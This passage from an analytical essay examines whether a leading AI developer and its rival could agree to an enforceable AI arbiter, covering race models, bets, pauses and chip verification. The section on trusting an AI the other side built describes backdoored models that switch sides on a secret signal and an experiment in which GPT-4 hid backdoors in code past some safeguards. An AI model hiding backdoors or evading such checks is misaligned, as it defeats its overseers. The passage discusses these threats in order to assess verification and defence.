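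The benefit of a deal shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win. In the running example, square-root parties need 49% and 9%, which leaves 42% to divide. Suppose they wait for the result of a large training run, which is equally likely to raise the leader's chance of winning to 90% or lower it to 50%. At 90%, they will need 81% and 1%, leaving 18%. At 50%, they will need 25% each, leaving 50%. The average left over is 34%, so by waiting they lose an average of 8% of the total.

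Forethought proved for its own example that waiting can never increase the expected surplus, provided both sides agree on the odds and revise them sensibly. The leader may still be tempted to wait, because the smallest share it would accept rises on average from 49% to 53%, so it may expect to negotiate a larger share later. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer the leader more now, out of the gains that delay would destroy.

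An early deal also commits the parties before they know much about what they are dividing. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. A similar review would make an arbiter less useful as insurance, because whoever had become stronger by then could demand better terms. The parties might also race to get ahead as the date approached.

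### When each side overrates itself

Suppose the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and the rival thinks it has a 50% chance. These add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is too optimistic. The table shows what each would demand from a perfect arbiter. The last column assumes that both sides also see a 30% chance that racing ends in catastrophe.

| How value grows with the share | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Total | Total with a 30% chance of catastrophe |
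|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 90% | 50% | 140% | 98% |
| Square root | 81% | 25% | 106% | 52% |
| Levels off quickly | 23% | 7% | 30% | 14% |

Parties whose wants are easily satisfied can reach a deal even without the danger, but the risk-neutral and square-root parties cannot. With the danger, the square-root parties need only 52% between them, however confident each is of winning. The risk-neutral parties can only just agree, and they couldn't if the arbiter had more than a 2% chance of failing.

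A little optimism doesn't prevent a deal if the parties are cautious enough. If both have square-root utility and the leader correctly puts its chance of winning at 70%, the rival could believe its own chance is 71% and still accept a deal, even though each side would consider itself the favourite.

The parties could try to correct each other's mistakes by comparing evidence, but both have reasons to mislead. Critch points out that a party can gain a larger share by exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes earlier research on arms races in which states hide their capabilities to get better terms, even when hiding them makes war more likely. An AI leader may also have an honest reason for secrecy, since its best evidence that it will win could be an unreleased model,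 and showing how the model works might help the rival catch up.

### How well do rivals judge each other?

The United States both underestimated and overestimated the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Soviet spies had probably sped up the work by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the mid-1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap", until photographs from U-2 spy planes showed far fewer Soviet long-range bombers than they had expected.

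The "missile gap" that followed was a larger mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

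According to the consent condition, a government that wrongly believes it is behind should accept a smaller share than its real position warrants. Soviet leaders similarly hoped that the United States might give way to their demands if it thought it had lost the missile race, but it built missiles faster instead. Nobody was offering the United States an enforceable settlement, and Khrushchev could hardly have invited inspectors without exposing his bluff about Soviet missiles.

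AI developers publish far more about their models than either superpower did about its missiles, but estimates of the American lead still conflict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that American developers have produced every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found instead that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times" since early 2025 and that the gap had effectively closed, with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026.

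The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which covered 447 models, found a gap of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. Developers also overstated their own models' scores by an average of five percentage points, about as large as the gap. The study found no significant difference in overstatement between American and Chinese developers.

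The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually measure the gap as how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's latest. That may not be the gap that matters to a leader deciding whether to sign, who needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's current model. The answer has to be forecast, and it depends on each side's chips and researchers and on how much AI speeds up their work. The measured gap can also change suddenly because companies release models at irregular intervals.

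These comparisons rest largely on released models. A company may be using a much better one internally, and Fudenberg and Koh found that such hidden progress can undermine pacing. The two countries may also want different things. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that China's top models were several months or more behind, but that its policymakers wanted AI to improve industry and public services, not to reach AGI. An American official impressed by the 14-month figure could honestly arrive at 90%, and a Chinese official impressed by the 1.4% figure could honestly arrive at 50%.

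### Does sharing information make a race safer?

If ignorance lets both sides overrate themselves, revealing more could correct that, but it may also make the race more dangerous if they then fail to agree.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a model of *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team's capability *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

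A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, while capability can add up to μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety the teams would choose in equilibrium under three conditions. Safety is capped at 1, even when the formulas give a higher value.

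- **No information:** teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each chooses s = μ/(en).
- **Private information:** each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Stronger teams are more careful because they can afford to be.
- **Public information:** every team knows every other team's capability. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e. If it were more careful than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

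The no-information formula comes from balancing a gain against a loss. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s·e/μ = 1/n.

The table applies the model to two teams.

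| Most that capability can add (μ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster: no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, it is always safest if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The condition describes companies less well if they can test each new AI model against the last.

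Public information about capabilities can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. When capabilities are public, the best team cuts corners whenever the second is close behind. When they are private, weak teams cut the most corners, but a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. As capability comes to matter more, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, which favors keeping capabilities private.

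Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, two states have scores k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, which again equal capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. When *m* is near zero, the outcome is close to a coin toss. When *m* is extremely large, the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Races with a larger *m* are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

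Both papers find that greater enmity raises the risk and that the no-information case is at least as safe as the private one. They differ on public information, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and when luck matters, even close rivals have less reason to take risks. In their main simulation, public information became more dangerous than private once *m* passed about 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.1 higher, a tenth of what it could gain by dropping every precaution, has a 65% chance of winning.

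A race may become more decisive as it nears the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and was spending heavily in secret. If AI follows this pattern, it is safer for the parties to reveal their capabilities early in the race than late.

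Some of the paper's other examples fit its model less well. It uses the missile gap to show the danger of private information, and suggests that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by proving what it could do. But most of that build-up was the production of more missiles, whereas the model describes an accident during the development of a new technology.

Neither model includes an agreement, so applying them to an arbiter requires a further inference. In the table's second row, openness raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. If two risk-neutral parties agree on the odds of winning, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 67% when capabilities are private and 58% when they are public. Openness therefore makes the arbiter more attractive, because the alternative is a more dangerous race. But the parties would face that race if they revealed everything and then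 failed to sign. They could reduce this risk by letting a trusted intermediary see both sides' evidence first and report only whether a deal looks possible.

### Betting on who is right

Parties that still disagree after sharing evidence can bet on their disagreement. In an example from Critch, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

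Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, set out the exact rule by which a jointly owned machine should shift its priorities. The machine is efficient if no other way of running it would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs. To be efficient, the machine must choose whatever action makes this sum largest at each step:

w<sub>1</sub>·P<sub>1</sub>·E<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>·P<sub>2</sub>·E<sub>2</sub>

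For each party, *w* is its starting priority, *P* is the probability of the machine's observations so far under the party's original beliefs, and *E* is how well the party would expect to do, given those observations, if the machine took that action. A party that predicted the observations well has a larger *P* and so gains priority.

Suppose the leader and the rival start with equal priority, and the leader thinks an event is 90% likely while the rival thinks it is 50% likely. If it happens, their priorities shift to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, which gives the leader 64% and the rival 36%. If it doesn't, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.5, which gives the leader 17% and the rival 83%. Using its own odds, each side expects an average share of about 60%.

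A bet can make a deal possible when overconfidence has blocked it. The leader and the rival could agree to test their best AI systems in a way that both consider a fair guide to who would win the race. Suppose the leader is 90% confident that its system will do better, and the rival thinks the odds are even. They could agree that the leader will get 95% of future resources if its system does better and 20% if it does worse.

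If each party values a share at its square root, the leader considers this bet as good as a sure 85%, more than the 81% it demands, and the rival considers it as good as a sure 31%, more than the 25% it demands. No fixed division could give them both that much. Risk-neutral parties would do no better by betting than by racing, even if the winner of the test took everything, so they would sign only if the race also carried some danger.

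The theorem doesn't determine the starting priorities. A machine that served only the leader would also be efficient, but no rival would agree to build it. The parties still have to find priorities that leave both better off than racing, and Critch's paper leaves that problem to later work. The parties also have to tell the machine honestly what they want and believe, although each might get more by lying.

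The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and remains unconvinced, which is hard to reconcile with secret models. If the leader is eager to bet on a test, the rival should suspect that the leader has seen results the rival hasn't. The rival may then refuse the bet, or it may lower its own estimate of winning, which might make an ordinary fixed division possible after all. Critch suggests that a party might give up some priority in return for the other's information, but does not work out how.

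Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to keep the contract after the machine has settled their bets. In the example, the loser would learn the result before the arbiter existed and would have a strong reason to withdraw. The parties would do better to install the arbiter first and hold the test afterwards, when neither could easily leave.

Bets could also help parties that disagree about safety. In a post on Critch's result, MIRI notes that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the aims its makers intend. MIRI hopes that formal ways of settling such disagreements will make cooperation more attractive than racing. A bet on whether a race would end in catastrophe is useless because nobody could collect after the catastrophe. The parties would have to bet on something they could observe safely, such as whether the next generation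 of models tries to deceive its testers.

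## How large a lead makes agreement possible?

A rival's bargaining power depends on how close it is to the leader. When two evenly matched parties each value a share at its square root, half of the total is left to divide after each gets the minimum it would accept. If the leader instead has a 95% chance of winning, less than a tenth is left, so it has little reason to sign.

A leader barely in front has more to gain from a deal but may not dare to start one. Before an arbiter exists, the leader would have to slow down, admit inspectors or explain its methods, and any of these could erase a lead of a month or two. A close rival is also more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a rival that is both close behind and very hostile will gamble on getting ahead by using a technology before it is safe.

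### Trading knowledge for restraint

Until an arbiter exists, a deal must last without an enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) works out how large the lead can be before such a deal fails. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the rival stays out of the race for the most powerful AI.

Their model has two states and an unlimited number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

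1. Each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a small chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
3. The state that knows more decides how much to share with the other.

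A discovery that both states have is worth half as much to each as it would be to a sole owner. After the breakthrough, the winner benefits in every round and the loser is harmed.

Under the deal, the leader gives the rival one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. The rival does no research. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and doesn't have to share it. The rival gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has already tried.

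In one of the paper's examples, a round of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, which is worth 0.9 a round to a sole owner. Each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough that wins the race. The winner then gains 1 a round, and the loser loses 4. The table shows what these settings imply for different leads. The gains are from keeping the deal rather than breaking it, measured in multiples of the cost of one round of research.

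| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Leader's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Rival's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 83% | −0.5 | 5.8 |

The deal lasts only if the lead is exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the rival has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its next discovery to itself, even though this restarts the race. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

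The effect depends on a large prize. If the loser's payoff falls by 1 a round instead of 4, the rival accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader refuses at every gap because it no longer fears a race enough to share. Discoveries must also be frequent, moderately valuable and individually unlikely to be the breakthrough. A rival that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything if discoveries are worth little, and no gap prevents a race if they are worth too much.

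*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the prize. In its model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is small, because nobody wins during a pause and a larger prize tempts both sides to cheat. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the leader is sure to win the prize if it keeps the deal. An arbiter falls between these two deals because it guarantees each side part of the prize.

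Stafford and Trager's deal has no enforcer, but in their example a reliable one would make a deal possible at any lead. The size of the lead therefore matters most while the parties have no enforcer. With a lead of three, the leader would be better off by 9.8 if both sides always kept the deal than if they raced from the start. It breaks the deal only because it is tempted to withhold each discovery it makes. If an arbiter compelled it to share, both sides would prefer the deal at any lead of two or more. With a lead of one, the leader would gain 16.6 and the rival would lose 4.1, so the leader could promise the rival part of the final prize as well and still come out ahead.

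### Why not simply pay the rival?

A leader might prefer to keep its knowledge to itself and pay its rival to stay out of the race. But each discovery would then widen the gap and weaken the rival's threat to resume racing. Eventually the leader could stop paying without provoking a race. A rival that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it begins. A single large payment is no better, because the rival can take the money and race anyway.

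Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the rival never falls further behind. Sharing works and payments fail when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, and in some cases they work when sharing doesn't. A guaranteed share under an arbiter is like a payment the leader can't stop, so the rival could accept it even with no hope of catching up later.

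In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the rival can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It can't benefit from its own discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would also expose it. Under some assumptions the rival would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. But if the breakthrough is far off or accidents do serious harm, the rival does better by complying, even when nobody is checking.

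In another version, the rival can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader promises to share one discovery every few rounds, and the rival resumes racing if one doesn't arrive. This can work too, although an honest leader may, through bad luck, run out of discoveries to share and set off a race. Each version hides the actions of only one side. Real governments would face both problems at once, and a secret AI project may be able to avoid the kind of accident that would reveal it.

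### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added articles guaranteeing access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

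Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers made this concession because some countries were close to having a bomb, and that most countries accepted it because they were not too close. Some historians disagree. One argues that the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and it also shared nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside. Protection by nuclear-armed allies gave many countries another reason not to build a bomb. Several studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so this help may even have spread them.

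The treaty is only partly comparable to a deal over AI. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so they weren't giving up a chance to get them first, and they were restraining weaker countries more than each other. The treaty is therefore better evidence that two leading powers could bring other countries into an arbiter agreement than that the leader would accept one with its main rival.

### How long does the opportunity last?

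A leader can consent to an arbiter only after the parties can build and check one together, and before the leader can win alone. They might extend that period by pausing AI development while they work on the arbiter. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculated how long such a pause could last.

In Gan's main example, the rival is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because most of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips, so a secret project to catch up would take less time the later it began. If it began two years into the pause, the rival would need only 5.7 months.

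The two countries can deter such a project if they are likely enough to detect it in time. In the example, a country values the pause at 2.5, an undetected breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If caught, it ends up in the race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%. When inspectors would uncover cheating at a rate of *m* times a month, their chance of uncovering it within *w* months is

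1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/w, so the countries need more inspection when they have less time to respond. But each gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing and won't pay more than that for inspections. At the assumed price, they need at least 6.9 months to detect a breakout, and after 18.9 months of pausing they have less than that.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
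|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

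The pause is harder to sustain when the race is either very close or very unequal. A rival with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for affordable inspections. If the leader would win most of the control in a race, the rival has less to gain from preserving the present balance and is more tempted to break the pause. An arbiter might reduce that temptation by promising the rival more than it could expect from a race.

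A pause can also start too early. When Gan assumed that racing from the start of the pause would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader preferred letting the rival advance to racing, so its threat to restart wasn't believable. After 6.1 months, safety research had made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the pause could hold only until month 10.4. The figures are illustrative, since Gan chose how much each country values survival and control. They suggest that the parties would have to do much of the preparation for an arbiter before pausing.

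### Trusting an AI that the other side built

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman described the main obstacle to building an arbiter early. Once AI science is mature, each country can use textbook knowledge to train its own AI adviser and ask it whether a proposed system is safe. Before then, if one country or company is well ahead, its rival doesn't know enough to assess the leader's AI. The leader also won't want to hand over the AI's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because they are the source of its bargaining power.

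Even if the leader handed over the weights, its rivals might not be able to rule out a backdoor. Shulman compared this to Windows, which Russia and China can search for deliberate security holes without being sure of finding them all. Someone could train an AI to behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then change sides. Sharing the training data would help, because rivals would have more places to look for signs of deception, but people have hidden vulnerabilities even in open-source software.

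This problem is worse for an arbiter than for an adviser. The parties could build an arbiter from older technology that both understand, but the leader's best AI might then be able to defeat it. To make the arbiter strong enough, the leader would probably have to contribute the methods it most wants to keep secret. A leader only a few months ahead would give away less, since its rival would soon have learned those methods anyway.

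Shulman suggested several ways to narrow the gap. Each side could have people it trusts help train and audit the system. Researchers could develop ways to find hidden loyalties or make them harmless, for example by retraining the AI or having several systems vote on each decision.

The rival could also use its weaker AI to cross-examine the leader's stronger one, since it is often easier to check an argument than to think of it. The stronger AI would have to follow strict rules, such as announcing its hypotheses before an experiment and letting cameras record the work. Developers could test the rules by training an AI to lie and seeing whether it could get past them. Shulman mentioned an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in code. The researchers' safeguards helped but didn't stop every attempt. Shulman thought such methods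 might settle some critical questions even if the parties still had no AI they fully trusted.

### What can inspectors check now?

Much of the work on verification concerns chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip verification into three tasks: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a data centre, and governments could halt the production of advanced chips because so few companies make them.

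An agreement would be most vulnerable to hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s, a common type of AI chip, but may miss smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty between the United States and China would require monitoring at any site with more than 16 H100s, so it relies heavily on sales records, power consumption, spies and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has found which data centres house them for only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. But if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, even a small number of hidden ones could matter.

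Some proposals would build verification into the hardware, so that chips could prove what they were running without revealing secrets. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), many international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that government and industry build test sites for this technology and one fully verifiable data centre.

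AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait to slow AI development. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. This would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that states can already steal most of them. Even if so, a leader that still has secrets would lose more from inspections than its rival would.

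Even when inspections are possible, the parties may disagree about how many are enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests.

### Will the two conditions overlap?

Agreement on an inspected pause is probably possible already, because human inspectors could start without new technology and no company or country can yet dominate the rest. MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI would weaken it.

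The conditions for agreeing to an arbiter probably don't overlap yet. Counting chips can help show that nobody is training a stronger AI, but it can't show whom an AI will obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Research into the inner workings of AI can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. More capable AI might help produce such evidence, but the leader would have that AI first and might soon be able to win alone. Without a pause, the period in which the leader could consent might be very short or never come.

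Cheaper inspections and shared safety research would lengthen that period by helping a pause last, as they do in Gan's example. A limit on new chips would also lengthen it, because growth in computing power makes a secret project faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race.

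Better verification may not be enough to change a leader's mind. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya reports no clear consensus on how much even proven verification technology would affect governments' decisions. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, objects that China is behind in several critical areas and so gains by slowing everyone else down. An enforced deal, unlike a simple pause, could answer this objection by guaranteeing the leader a larger share.

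IFP also recommends extending the American lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, to gain time and leverage. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader delays the rival's catching up by about three months. This makes a deal safer for the leader by giving it longer to respond to cheating. But a longer lead also raises the leader's chance of winning alone, and past some point it removes the leader's reason to sign a deal.

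## Could the leader win first and share afterwards?

A leader could refuse an arbiter, try to win first, and then offer the rest of the world a generous settlement. If a modest share would satisfy it, it could do this while giving up little that it values. This plan is the strongest alternative to an arbiter, and two well-known versions of it date from 2024.

### Two plans from 2024

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading American AI company, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by growing quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated,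 until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that no arms-control treaty could survive a close race because the temptation to break out would be too great. He therefore argued that the United States needed a healthy lead, part of which it could spend on safety. Once it was clearly going to win, he thought, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

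The Chinese government would see these offers as very different, because Aschenbrenner's would leave it in power, while Amodei's would require it to support a coalition that promotes democracy.

### What has changed since

Amodei has kept revising his plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and he did not see how anyone could convince them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. But he thought denying them chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

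An arbiter is meant to provide the enforcement Amodei found lacking, but he also fears a world in which several powers hold each other in check while each uses AI to repress its own people. An arbiter that guaranteed the Chinese government's share could make that world permanent.

His next version, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), is more open to outsiders. Each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that aren't natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting the use of AI for repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Until then, members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

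In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. He changed it only in part, since he also urged Washington in the same essay not to sell powerful chips to China.

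On 6 December he went a little further, saying he would support a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of China joining "very low" but saying "we should try". This is a shift from January, when he saw no way to persuade China, although a pause requires much less of a leader than an arbiter does.

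### The case against any treaty

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes any settlement. It argues that the United States should deny AI technology to China and its allies as broadly as possible, without seeking their cooperation, and develop its own as fast as it can.

They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, because American courts would enforce the rules in the United States while the Chinese Communist Party would block enforcement in China. They also think inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change an inspector could see.

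Not all of the historical examples count against an arbiter. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it, and an arbiter is meant to solve that problem. The objection about inspections is harder to answer, because an arbiter could punish only the cheating it detected.

But the strategy Dodge and Hochberg prefer needs monitoring too. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the main inputs to AI will last another five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it last ten. They also say the present controls leak badly. In one review of public tender documents, at least 11 Chinese entities were seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. To stop this, the United States would have to track chips much as it would under a treaty, but without China's help.

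Amodei compares his offer of shared benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of this technology, and some of the people trained to use it, ended up in weapons programmes. A winner that shared its best AI could arm its rivals in the same way. It could share only the products of AI, such as medicines, but then other countries would depend on its continued goodwill.

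### What the leader would gain

A leader that wins first can decide what to give once it knows how much there is to share. It also avoids relying on a rival government or on a machine that the rival helped to build, and it can set the terms itself. Amodei's coalition, for example, could make its help conditional on civil liberties, a condition the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept in a treaty between equals.

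If the rival believed the promise, the leader might not have to race. Suppose, as in the running example, that each party values a share at its square root, that there is no risk of catastrophe, and that the leader promises its rival 20% of everything for standing aside. The rival has a 0.3 chance of winning a race, so it should accept if it is at least 67% sure that the leader will keep its word (0.67 × √0.2 ≈ 0.3). The leader then keeps 80%, which it values at 0.89, compared with 0.7 for racing.

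The leader's likelihood of keeping its promise plays the same role here as the arbiter's reliability in the consent condition. To hold off racing, the rival would have to be 95% sure the leader would keep its promise if offered 10%, and 47% sure if offered 40%. A rival that thought the leader only 30% likely to keep its word would race unless promised everything.

### Would a rival believe the promise?

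Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay suggest that few in China would believe a promise to share later. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed while asking for controls that would slow China down and widen the American lead. The ministry was responding to a company executive, not to an offer from the American government, but Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security.

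These are reasons to distrust American offers, but they don't amount to a Chinese case for dominance. They resemble Dodge and Hochberg's argument in that each side reads the other's proposals for restraint as an attempt to gain an advantage.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs essay, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. Export controls and military AI may seem defensive to Washington, but China has to plan for what a stronger United States could do. If China expects to be dominated, it has reason to resist while it still can, by sabotage or by racing harder.

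China will choose whether to resist long before the race ends, so its distrust of the promise matters even if, as supporters of the coalition could reply, it will eventually be too weak to refuse. Xiang's complaint was about the combination of cooperation and containment, which suggests that restraint could reduce China's suspicion. Supporters could argue instead that China would be suspicious whatever the United States did. The leader could test whether the complaint was sincere by giving up something valuable early, such as some of its chip controls, but it would lose part of its lead if it was not.

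### Would the winner control what it built?

The physicist Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) objects to the plan on different grounds, calling the contest a "suicide race". He expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI, because it will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that it will stay under control. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

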